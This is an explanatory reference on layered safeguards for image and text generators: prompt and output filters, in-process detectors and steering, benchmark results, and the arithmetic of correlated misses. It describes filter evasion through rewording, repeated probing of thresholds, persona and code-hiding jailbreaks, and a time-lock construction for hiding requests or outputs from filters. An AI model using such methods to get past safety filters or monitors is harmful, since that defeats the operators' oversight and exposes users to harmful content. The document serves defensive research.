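# Adding safeguards inside the generation process to prompt and output filters: how the layers work and whether the combination helps

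## Where safeguards can act in an image or text generator

Image and text generators are machine-learning systems that turn a written request, called the prompt, into a picture or text. Companies that run them usually add two filters. A prompt filter checks the request before generation begins, and can be anything from a list of banned words to a trained text classifier. An output filter checks the finished picture or text before the user receives it. More recently, researchers have added in-process safeguards, which act during generation. These either detect harmful content and stop the run or steer the run away from it, and most do so by reading the generator's internal state.

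Each of these checks is a layer. Security engineers use the term "defence in depth" for combining layers so that one may catch what another misses. Whether a layer inside the generation process adds much to the prompt and output filters depends on what the generator computes between the request and the result.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in repeated passes. The common kind is the latent diffusion model, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced to save computing power. It removes noise from a latent, a compressed numerical form of the image, and converts the latent to pixels only at the end. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely studied open model, a 512 by 512 pixel image corresponds to a latent of 64 by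 64 positions with four numbers each, about a fiftieth of the data.

Suppose a user asks for a red bicycle against a brick wall. A text encoder first turns the words into a list of vectors, called embeddings. The program then fills a latent with random numbers. A neural network, the denoiser, uses the latent, the step number and the embeddings to predict which part of the latent is noise. The embeddings enter through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each position in the latent draw on the words most relevant to it. The program subtracts some of the predicted noise and runs the denoiser again. Each pass is a denoising step, and researchers commonly use 50 steps. After the last step, a decoder converts the latent to pixels in a single pass.

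Training explains why the intermediate states carry so much information. Developers take the latent $z_0$ of a real image, mix in random noise $\epsilon$, and train the denoiser to recover that noise:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains at noise level $t$. At every step, once the denoiser has predicted $\epsilon$, the program can estimate the finished latent by solving the same equation for $z_0$, which takes one line of arithmetic.

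Many newer models use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself, but the finished image can still be estimated partway through generation. *InGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, decoded such estimates from Z-Image-Turbo, a model that needs only nine steps. By the third or fourth step, the estimate showed a recognisable scene, while the latent still looked like noise.

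The layout may be readable even sooner than that. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, recorded the activations (the numbers passing between a network's layers) of Stable Diffusion 1.4 during the first of 50 steps. From these alone they could predict fairly well where each object would end up, even though the model's estimate of the image contained no visual clue yet. They also edited the activations at different stages. Early edits moved objects around, edits in the middle of the run could change the style but not the composition, and edits near the end changed only minor texture. A safeguard meant to change the content of a picture would therefore need to act early, when the image is also noisiest and hardest to read.

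### Classifier-free guidance

One detail of the denoising loop matters for nearly everything that follows. Left to itself, a diffusion model tends to follow the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, fixed this by running the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerating the difference:

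$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

With $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $s = 1$ the model makes its ordinary prediction. Larger values make the image match the prompt more closely, with some loss of variety; 7.5 is a common setting for Stable Diffusion. Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight $w$, where $s = 1 + w$. A single network can predict both with and without the prompt because developers blank out the prompt at random during training. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method.

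The bracket in the formula gives a direction from "any image" towards "an image matching the prompt". A steering method can compute a similar direction for an unwanted concept, such as nudity, and subtract it. Detectors can use the bracket too. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the denoiser's internal activations with and without the prompt and treat the difference as a warning signal. Guidance already requires both computations, so the signal takes almost no extra computation.

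### How a language model writes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces a reply one token at a time rather than refining a whole output. For each token in the conversation so far, each layer of the network computes a vector of activations. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

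This gives a safeguard two things to read while the reply is under way. One is the activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes them as input, and in the simplest version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use as their starting point, it is a weighted sum squeezed into a probability:

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

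Here $\psi_t$ is the set of activations at token $t$, from one or more layers, $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled conversations. A safeguard can also read the text itself instead of the generator's activations. A streaming classifier is a separate model that checks the reply in batches of tokens as they appear and can cut it off part-way. It counts as an in-process safeguard because it acts during generation.

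Stopping generation late is generally less safe for text than for images. Nobody can see an image before the decoder has run, so stopping at step 40 of 50 protects as fully as stopping at step 5, though it wastes more computation. Chat services usually show text as the model writes it, so a safeguard that reacts at token 400 has already let the user read 399 tokens. An output filter that waits for the complete reply has to hold all of it back until it has checked it.

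### Stopping, steering and retraining

Put together, the possible points of intervention look like this.

| When the safeguard acts | Image generator | Text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation | Word list or classifier on the prompt or its embeddings | Word list or classifier on the prompt |
| During generation | Detector on the predicted noise, latent or activations; steering of the denoising steps | Activation probe; streaming classifier; steering of activations |
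| On the finished output | Classifier on the decoded image | Classifier on the complete reply |

In-process detection can stop generation early but doesn't otherwise change the generator's computation. At a few chosen steps, *FlowGuard* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses little compute to make a rough picture from the latent, filters out some of the noise and has a classifier score the result. If the score passes a threshold, the program returns nothing and never runs the decoder. Otherwise, generation continues. The detector of Li and colleagues takes readings at steps 5, 10 and 15 and decides once, after step 15, so a blocked request skips the remaining 35 steps.

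Steering changes the generation process and still delivers an image. *Keep It CALM* (2026) describes a method that corrects the denoiser's output during the first 30% of the steps, which fits the finding that composition settles early. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small auditing model looks for unsafe regions in the intermediate images, and only those regions are repainted. Steering can give a user with a borderline request a usable picture instead of a refusal, but its errors are harder to notice. Users can see a mistaken refusal and complain about it, whereas mistaken steering gives them a different picture from the one they requested without telling them.

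Both approaches leave the generator's weights (its learned parameters) unchanged. Retraining changes them, but it is easy to confuse with in-process safeguards because the descriptions can sound alike. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes "circuit breakers" that interrupt a language model as it begins a harmful answer. The method fine-tunes the model so that the internal states behind harmful answers turn into something useless, and nothing monitors the model at run time. This adds no computation per request, but an operator has to train the model again to loosen or tighten the safeguard, whereas a detector or a steering term can be adjusted quickly without retraining.

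### How researchers score a safeguard

Four metrics recur in the evidence. Suppose a detector scores each request between 0 and 1, and someone tests it on 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests. Of the harmful requests, 18 score 0.9, one scores 0.5 and one scores 0.2. Of the harmless requests, 15 score 0.1, four score 0.6 and one scores 0.95.

The operator blocks every request that scores 0.8 or higher. Two of the 20 harmful requests get through. If the generator produces harmful output for both, the attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests for which the attacker obtains harmful output, is 10%. If it does so for only one, the rate is 5%, so a detector's misses set an upper limit on the attack success rate. One of the 20 harmless requests is blocked, so the false refusal rate is 5%.

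Both figures depend on where the operator puts the threshold, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the share of all harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful request has the higher score, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, the harmful request scores higher in 372 of the 400 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.93.

Suppose the operator insists on catching 95% of harmful requests, or 19 out of 20. The threshold then has to drop to 0.5, which blocks five of the 20 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 25%. In practice, too, a detector with a high AUROC can have a false-positive rate this high. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that reads the predicted noise. On plainly worded requests, its AUROC was 0.955, but its false-positive rate at 95% detection was 26%.

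The acceptable rate of false refusals also matters. Li and colleagues compare image detectors at a setting where each blocks 5% of harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues report that their text system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, a hundredth of that rate. The traffic differs, so these figures don't show which system is better, but a service would probably soon switch off a safeguard that refused one harmless request in twenty.

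Steering methods do not classify content as harmful or safe, so AUROC does not apply to them. Researchers instead generate images and have a classifier or a person decide which are harmful. The resulting attack success rate is only as reliable as those decisions.

### The case for an in-process layer

The strongest short argument for in-process safeguards is that an attacker can disguise a request, but the generator must still represent the harmful content to produce it. The rest of this reference tests that argument. Zou and colleagues made an early version of it in 2024, arguing that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicited it. They added that an attacker has to keep control throughout generation's many steps, so each step is another chance to interfere.

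There is some direct evidence for images. Yang, Shi and colleagues ran sexual prompts from a public test set through Stable Diffusion 1.5, along with versions disguised by an automated attack. On a two-dimensional map of the prompt embeddings, the plain and disguised requests fell into separate clusters, so a filter trained on the plain requests could easily miss the disguised ones. On a map of the predicted noise, the two groups overlapped heavily. This fits the argument, but it covers only one attack, one kind of content and one older model, and such maps can mislead.

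The evidence for text is more mixed. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, that separates harmful from harmless material, and measured this signal under three classes of successful attack. Attacks that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal while the model processed the prompt, but it returned strongly over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Attacks that gave the model a persona suppressed a separate signal for refusing, but not the harm signal. In both cases the harm signal was present while the model wrote its reply, so an external safeguard could use it to stop the model when the model doesn't stop itself. The harm signal during writing was clearly weaker for attacks that hid the request in program code.

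The generator has to represent the content somewhere, but a particular detector may still miss it. A detector is a small classifier trained on a limited set of examples, and an attacker who can experiment against it may find harmful content that it scores as harmless, which researchers call an adaptive attack. *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic's account of its own text safeguards, asserts that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than outputs, but gives no measurements to support this. Even a good detector multiplies the protection of the outer filters only if it tends to fail on different requests from the ones they miss.

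The argument for safeguards inside the generator also does not apply to some harms. For example, a portrait of a real person made without consent may be indistinguishable inside the generator from one made with consent.

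## Why filters on the prompt and the finished output can fail

Most prompt and output filters apply a rule that stays the same whatever an attacker does, and they don't read the generator's internal state. Many of their known failures follow fairly directly from these rules.

### How a prompt filter decides

A word list blocks any prompt that contains a listed word. This is fast, and an operator can always see why the filter refused a request. But the list matches spelling rather than meaning, so a synonym passes.

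Other filters compare meanings. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, describe one that stores a set $U$ of unsafe phrases. A sentence encoder $f$ turns the phrases and the prompt $p$ into vectors, and the filter flags the prompt if

$$\max_{r \in U} \cos\big(f(p), f(r)\big) > \tau$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the rule catches anything close enough in meaning to a stored phrase. The filter also flags prompts that are close to both a list of sensitive places and a list of inappropriate acts, because an act such as pole dancing may be acceptable at a party but not in a congress.

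A trained text classifier has no stored phrases. Developers give it prompts labelled harmful or harmless, and it learns a boundary between them.

Latent Guard and GuardT2I, two designs from 2024, work on the embeddings that the generator's own text encoder produces. If the generator interprets a nonsense word as nudity, the embeddings should carry some trace of that meaning. Latent Guard adds a small trained network on top of the encoder that places a prompt near any blocked concept it contains, even one expressed indirectly. The filter blocks prompts within a set distance of a listed concept, and operators can edit the list without retraining. GuardT2I uses a large language model to translate the embeddings back into ordinary language (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *SafeGuider*). Checking the translation can reveal what the original wording disguised, and a translation that differs greatly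 from the prompt is itself suspicious.

Qi and colleagues built a simpler filter of the same family. They found that in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the embedding of the end-of-prompt marker captures the meaning of the whole prompt and differs noticeably between harmless and adversarial prompts. Their filter is a three-layer network that takes only this embedding as input. All of these designs are prompt filters because they run before the first denoising step, but they use a component of the generator.

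### How an image checker decides

The best-documented image checker is the one released with Stable Diffusion in 2022. Its developers published the code but not the list of things it looks for, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the rest. The checker passes the finished image through CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps pictures and captions into a shared space of embeddings. It then compares the image's embedding $e$ with 17 stored concept embeddings $c_k$, each with its own threshold $\tau_k$, and blacks out the image if

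$$\cos(e, c_k) > \tau_k \quad \text{for any } k$$

The checker becomes stricter, lowering all 17 thresholds, if the image is close to any of three further "special care" concepts, all depictions of children. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly by trying likely words until the embeddings matched. All 17 concerned nudity or sex.

Many newer checkers are vision-language models, which take an image as input and respond in text. Developers fine-tune them on labelled images or give them a written policy to apply. Meta's Llama Guard 4 can take the prompt along with the image.

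### How the failures follow from the designs

A prompt filter checks the words in a prompt, but harmless words can produce a harmful picture. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "zombie", which image generators associate with gore. An operator could add the word to the filter's list, but the filter would then block someone who wants a zombie on a Halloween poster. They also give the example of "naked running is forbidden", which can produce a picture of naked running because image generators can't reliably depict a prohibition.

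Trained classifiers are least reliable on prompts unlike those in their training data. When Qi and colleagues tested commercial prompt filters, attack success rates ranged from 2.06% to 99.16%, depending on the filter and the attack. Against their own filter, attacks that reword the request succeeded 1.34% to 5.48% of the time, and attacks that insert odd symbols succeeded at most 1.12% of the time. These results include kinds of attack absent from the filter's training data. They are good evidence that embeddings help, though existing attack prompts are easier to block than prompts tuned to the filter.

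An image checker can match only the concepts it covers. Stable Diffusion's checker let violent images through because none of its 17 concepts referred to violence. It also relies on a single embedding that summarises the entire picture, so a harmful element that makes up a small part of the picture counts for less. The same crude matching produces false alarms. Rando and colleagues asked for images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15, none of them explicit. When they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none.

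Repeated attempts can also get past a fixed threshold. Each picture or refusal shows the user whether the request passed, and *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers use this signal to map the boundary. Even retrying without using the signal can work. If 2% of rewordings pass the filter and still produce the harmful picture, and each attempt is independent, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. An automated search that learns from each answer should need fewer attempts.

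*Disciplined Diffusion* proposes editing out the harmful region and returning the rest of the picture, so that the attacker never gets a plain refusal. This probably slows the attacker's search, but the attacker can still see from the picture whether an attempt worked. Limiting attempts and suspending accounts address the problem more directly, but they don't help when people run an open model on their own computers, where they can search without limit or remove the filters.

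### What recent benchmarks found

Stable Diffusion's checker catches roughly what its concept list implies it would. Jang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *CuRSE-Bench*, ran it on images generated from 1,680 standard harmful prompts in 13 categories. It passed 93.3% of the images overall but only 35.8% in the sexual category. Some of the prompts produce harmless images, so 93.3% somewhat overstates how often the checker misses harmful ones, but this is less likely to explain the gap between categories.

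Newer checkers also have gaps. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied images that are harmful because of what they help people do, such as forged records or diagrams that guide a dangerous act. It tested five dedicated safety checkers on 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same visual types.

| Checker (image only) | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
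|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate, so its flags were almost useless on this material. Llama Guard 4 improved to 43.0% when it received the prompt along with the image.

But Zhu and colleagues also got much better results from a checker outside the generator by changing what they asked it. They gave GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, a written safety policy, and it caught 62.6% of the harmful images. They then split the question into separate conditions, such as whether the picture contains the relevant content and whether its layout supports the harmful use. With this change, GPT-5.4 caught 90.8% and a much smaller open model caught 80.4%, at an average of 1.57 model calls per image.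 Neither model flagged any of the 200 harmless images. The researchers wrote the conditions around the same categories of harm that define the benchmark, so results elsewhere will probably be worse. And with only 200 harmless images, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, some 30 times the flag rate of Anthropic's text system.

Checkers also disagree about what counts as unsafe. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of training data, ran four checkers on the same 7.94 million images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21%, ShieldGemma 1.72%, Stable Diffusion's checker 2.43% and Llama Guard 3 12.76%. The sets of flagged images overlapped little, and the published figures imply that Stable Diffusion's checker flagged only about three in ten of the images that LlavaGuard flagged. Some of this disagreement reflects different policies rather than errors, since a checker for nudity shouldn't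 flag a weapon. Still, an attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on which checker a researcher uses to count successes.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison of prompt filters. It tests different filters with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counts the harmful prompts that still produce at least one harmful image in two attempts, as judged by an AI model.

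| Filter | Explicit sexual | Bloody | Logos | All 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 67.6% | 73.7% | 79.0% |
| Word list | 2.1% | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 1.3% | 26.1% | 62.7% | 17.0% |
| Image checker for sexual content | 17.2% | 67.0% | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| Q16, a broader image checker | 83.4% | 18.0% | 72.0% | 51.0% |
| All four together | 0.0% | 11.2% | 2.3% | 8.9% |

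The combined text and image filters were harder to pass than any single filter, but by only three percentage points compared with the word list. That comparison overstates how well the word list works, because the researchers wrote it for this dataset. The measure also leaves out harmless prompts, so a filter could score well even if it refused far too many of them.

Jang and colleagues found far weaker protection from filtering at both stages. They wrote prompts for scenes that look ordinary to most people but carry a harmful meaning in one culture, such as a scene containing a number that stands for a censored political event. A native speaker from the region confirmed that each prompt was harmful there. In a subset of these prompts, an average of 96.3% passed both the text filter and the image filter across five image systems. The failures were not limited to regional symbols. The benchmark's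 control prompts, whose harm can be recognized without local knowledge, also passed both filters about 88% of the time.

The results for the control prompts give some support for combining filters. On one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text filter blocked 7.9% of these prompts, the image filter blocked 8.6%, and the two together blocked 16.4%, so they caught almost entirely different prompts. Adding the second filter roughly doubled the share blocked, but the total was still poor because each filter was weak.

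Jang and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 4 on the prompts. It blocked 54.4% of the culture-specific prompts and 50.5% of the controls, but only 37.1% of the prompts about religious symbols. Meta built Llama Guard 4 to moderate conversations, so a filter built for image requests might do better.

Neither of these prompt-filter results covers false refusals. Zhao and colleagues report both missed harmful prompts and false refusals, but only for their own system on two datasets they made. Its errors varied across the four language models it used. With the smallest model, it missed about a third of the harmful prompts in the dataset of ambiguous requests and flagged at most 0.3% of the harmless ones. On the other dataset, with a different model, it caught every prompt that broke social norms but flagged 6.6% of the harmless ones. An operator who wanted few misses and few false alarms would have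 to test each model on realistic traffic, which contains far more harmless requests than either dataset.

### The undecidability and encoding arguments

Benchmarks can show that particular filters are poor, but not that better ones are impossible. Two theoretical papers on language models try to show the latter. One of them, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), makes two main arguments about "semantic censorship", which means filtering text by its meaning rather than by the presence of particular strings.

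The first reason concerns text that contains computer programs. No filter can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would ever delete the user's files. Adding a file-deleting command after the last line of a harmless program $Q$ creates a program that deletes files only if $Q$ finishes, so a filter that could always detect file deletion could also determine whether $Q$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs. Rice's theorem, which Glukhov and colleagues use, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes.

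This rules out a filter that is right about every program, but not one that blocks every program it can't verify or one that is right about nearly all the programs people request. As the paper acknowledges, the theorem also assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. Antivirus software has the same theoretical limit and is still useful, though far from perfect.

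The second argument covers replies of limited length, and needs three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes to its own reply.
- The user may know how to decode the reply when the filter does not.
- A harmful text remains harmful in coded form if its recipient can decode it.

Suppose the filter allows at least one reply, such as "The weather is mild", and forbids at least one harmful text. Some reversible code turns the harmful text into "The weather is mild". The user might have that code, so the sentence might be an encoding of the harmful text, and by the third assumption the filter must forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every other allowed reply, so a consistent filter must allow everything or forbid everything.

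The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on treating any possible hidden meaning as an actual one, whereas a practical filter can block replies based on how likely a hidden meaning is. Most codes also produce output that looks scrambled, not natural sentences about the weather. A filter could block such output, though it would also refuse some legitimate data and code. The strict result covers only filters that check the reply alone, and a filter that also receives the prompt may find the instructions for the code there. The result also depends on a model that can follow arbitrary coding instructions, so it is much more relevant to text generators than to image generators.

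Glukhov and colleagues also raise the more practical concern that a user may ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble something harmful from them. Neither a filter nor a safeguard inside the generator can detect this if it checks each conversation separately. The paper recommends treating the problem as one of computer security, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

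### The cryptographic argument

The main theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Filters usually do, because one that needed as much computation as the model would roughly double the total. The theorem also requires that the filter let ordinary prompts through and that there be many different ordinary prompts.

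The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but slow to solve. In the version the paper uses, solving the puzzle means computing

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes. Without them, the only known way is to square $r$ over and over, $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help. Whoever made the puzzle knows $p$ and $q$ and can shorten the exponent. Take $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. A solver starts from 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time, and ends at 16. The maker computes $(p-1)(q-1) = 60$, notes that $2^{10} = 1024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets $2^4 = 16$ straight away. With large primes and a $t$ in the billions, the solver needs billions of steps and the maker only a few thousand.

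The rest of the construction hides such a puzzle inside an ordinary prompt:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from the puzzle's solution. To anyone without time to solve the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A program that writes ordinary prompts picks each word partly at random, so it uses up a stream of random bits. The attacker substitutes the puzzle and the encrypted request for that stream. The result might be a question about growing tomatoes, and it has essentially the same statistical properties as any other prompt from the program.
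3. A specially built model recovers the bits from the choice of words, spends the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A fast filter can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, because that would mean distinguishing the puzzle from random bits, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model publishes a key that attackers can use, a related construction defeats even filters with much more computing time than the model.

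For output filters, the paper shows that a model can hide a puzzle in the wording of its replies in the same way. A reply counts as harmful if solving the puzzle reveals a harmful message, and no efficient filter can tell, even one that runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues point out that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise, so their theorem applies only to harm that nobody can compute efficiently from the text. That may include the subtle long-term consequences of a business plan, but it doesn't include nudity in a picture.

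The theorems prove that there are models no such filter can protect, but not that any deployed model is one of them, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct behaves in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had looked like a theoretical edge case. This is a fair warning about a model whose developer might be malicious or whose training an attacker has tampered with. For an ordinary image generator, the theorems give no estimate of how often filters will fail, and the benchmarks are much more informative.

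### Does this justify looking inside the generator?

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters external to the model's internals cannot achieve safety. Their construction gives some reason to think a detector inside the generator can, though it doesn't prove it. The model has to decrypt the hidden request before answering it, so the request then exists in readable form somewhere in the computation. A detector that reads the right activations at the right moment doesn't need to solve the puzzle that hides the request.

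But the theorem doesn't show that such a detector would recognise what it reads. Someone who can build a model to decode secret messages could presumably also build it to scramble its internal representations. Glukhov and colleagues don't analyse methods that read internal representations, but they remark that reliable detection could be hard to guarantee there too. So the formal results rule out one way of guaranteeing detection but don't establish another.

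Most internal detectors work like the external filters. An activation probe compares a weighted sum with a threshold, much as Stable Diffusion's checker does with a similarity score. If the weights and threshold stay fixed, as a word list does, an attacker who sees whether each request succeeds can search for the probe's boundary. A probe trained without examples of a regional hate symbol will probably miss that symbol, as an image checker would.

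A safeguard inside the generator can use different evidence from a filter outside it. This gives it a real advantage over a prompt filter, which checks only the request, but its advantage over an output filter on images is much less clear. An attacker who wants a harmful picture needs the harm to appear in the finished image, where it is sharper than in any half-denoised latent. With text, the finished reply can be encoded while the activations may still represent its plain meaning, though perhaps more faintly.

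Stable Diffusion's 2022 checker never covered violence, so it is a poor baseline for judging how well an in-process detector catches violent images. A more useful baseline is a current vision-language model that receives the prompt, the finished picture and a policy covering the harm in question.

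## When a second layer adds protection: the arithmetic

Suppose a prompt filter misses 20% of harmful requests and an in-process detector misses 10%. If the detector does as well on the requests that the filter missed as on the others, 2% of harmful requests pass both layers (20% × 10%). If the two layers tend to miss the same requests, more than 2% pass both. The most that can pass both is 10%, in which case the filter adds nothing to the detector.

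### The formula for two layers

For each request in a fixed set of harmful requests, let $M_1$ be 1 if the filter misses it and 0 if not, and define $M_2$ the same way for the detector. The averages of $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. A request passes both layers only when $M_1$ and $M_2$ are both 1, so the share that passes both is the average of $M_1M_2$.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when the two numbers tend to be 1 together. The covariance equals the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations, and a number that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. So

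$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to safeguards around language models. With $p_1 = 0.2$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the square root is 0.12, and the formula becomes $0.02 + 0.12\rho$.

| Correlation of misses | Harmful requests that pass both | Share of the filter's misses that the detector also misses | Chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts |
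|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 2% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 40% | 98% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 50% | over 99% |

The correlation can't exceed about 0.67 here. Both layers together can't miss more than the 10% that the detector misses alone, and $0.02 + 0.12\rho$ reaches 0.10 when $\rho$ is 0.67. At that point every request the detector misses is also one the filter misses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the limit for any two miss rates, where $p_1$ is the smaller:

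$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

In this example, a correlation of 0.6 is 90% of the maximum. Because the maximum depends on the miss rates, correlations from pairs with different miss rates are hard to compare directly.

The third column of the table is the most useful in practice. With a correlation of 0.5, the detector misses 10% of all harmful requests but 40% of those that got past the filter. It still helps by stopping the other 60%, but the 10% overall miss rate makes it look much more effective as a second layer than it is.

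### Repeated attempts

The last column applies the earlier calculation for 50 rewordings to the chance of passing both layers. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier attempts. This is unrealistic, and the resulting figures could be too high or too low.

Some harmful goals are much harder to achieve than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna-7B, an older open language model, with 100 harmful goals, both without safeguards and with each of seven safeguards. The choice of goal accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. Repeated attempts are therefore less effective than the table suggests. If attempts succeed 4% of the time for half of the goals and never for the other half, the average success rate is still 2%, but 50 attempts at each goal achieve only about 44% of the goals, instead of the 64% expected if every goal had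 a 2% success rate.

On the other hand, attackers learn from refusals, and a prompt that worked once will often work again. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) similarly notes that intruders who find a hole in a computer system may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. The number of harmful outputs then depends less on the miss rate than on how quickly the operator notices.

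### Why layers miss the same requests

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program. If each of two versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one in a million. Knight and Leveson tested for independence in the 1980s. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. The paper also cites a recent study of programs written by AI models, in which a majority vote among five models gave less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have given. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that using several versions helps, but no agreement on how much.

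Two layers that share no code or training data can still fail together if some requests are hard for both. Littlewood and Strigini model this by giving each detector a separate miss probability for each possible attack. Even if two detectors err independently on any particular attack, their joint miss rate over all attacks is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss probabilities, which is positive when the same attacks tend to be hard for both.

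Suppose 80% of harmful requests are plainly worded and 20% are disguised. An operator can add one of two detectors to a prompt filter, and each detector misses 10% of all harmful requests. Assume errors are independent within each type of request.

| | Plain requests missed | Disguised requests missed | All requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Detector A | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
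| Detector B | 12.5% | 0% | 10% |
| Filter and A | 0.1% | 32% | 6.5% |
| Filter and B | 0.6% | 0% | 0.5% |

The detectors have identical miss rates, but the combination with B lets through a thirteenth as many harmful requests. It also lets through less than the 2% expected if the layers missed requests independently. Littlewood and Strigini stress that layers can do better than independence. The ideal second layer is strongest against the requests that tend to get past the first, even if it is mediocre against others.

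If disguising a request made no difference to an in-process detector, the detector would miss 10% of both plain and disguised harmful requests, and 2% of harmful requests would pass both layers. For fewer to pass, the detector would have to do better on disguised requests than on plain ones, and the claim that a generator must represent what it produces gives no reason to expect this. So if wording is the only thing that makes requests hard for the filter, the case for safeguards inside the generator supports, at best, the conclusion that the two layers' misses are independent.

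Other things can make requests hard for both layers. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that if a prompt classifier can't parse Telugu written in Latin letters, the output classifier can't either, so multiplying miss rates measured in English doesn't give the combined miss rate for these requests. They also expect layers built from the same model family to fail together. Yang's measurements fit this, since language model judges missed many of the same cases, while a list of text rules mostly missed different ones.

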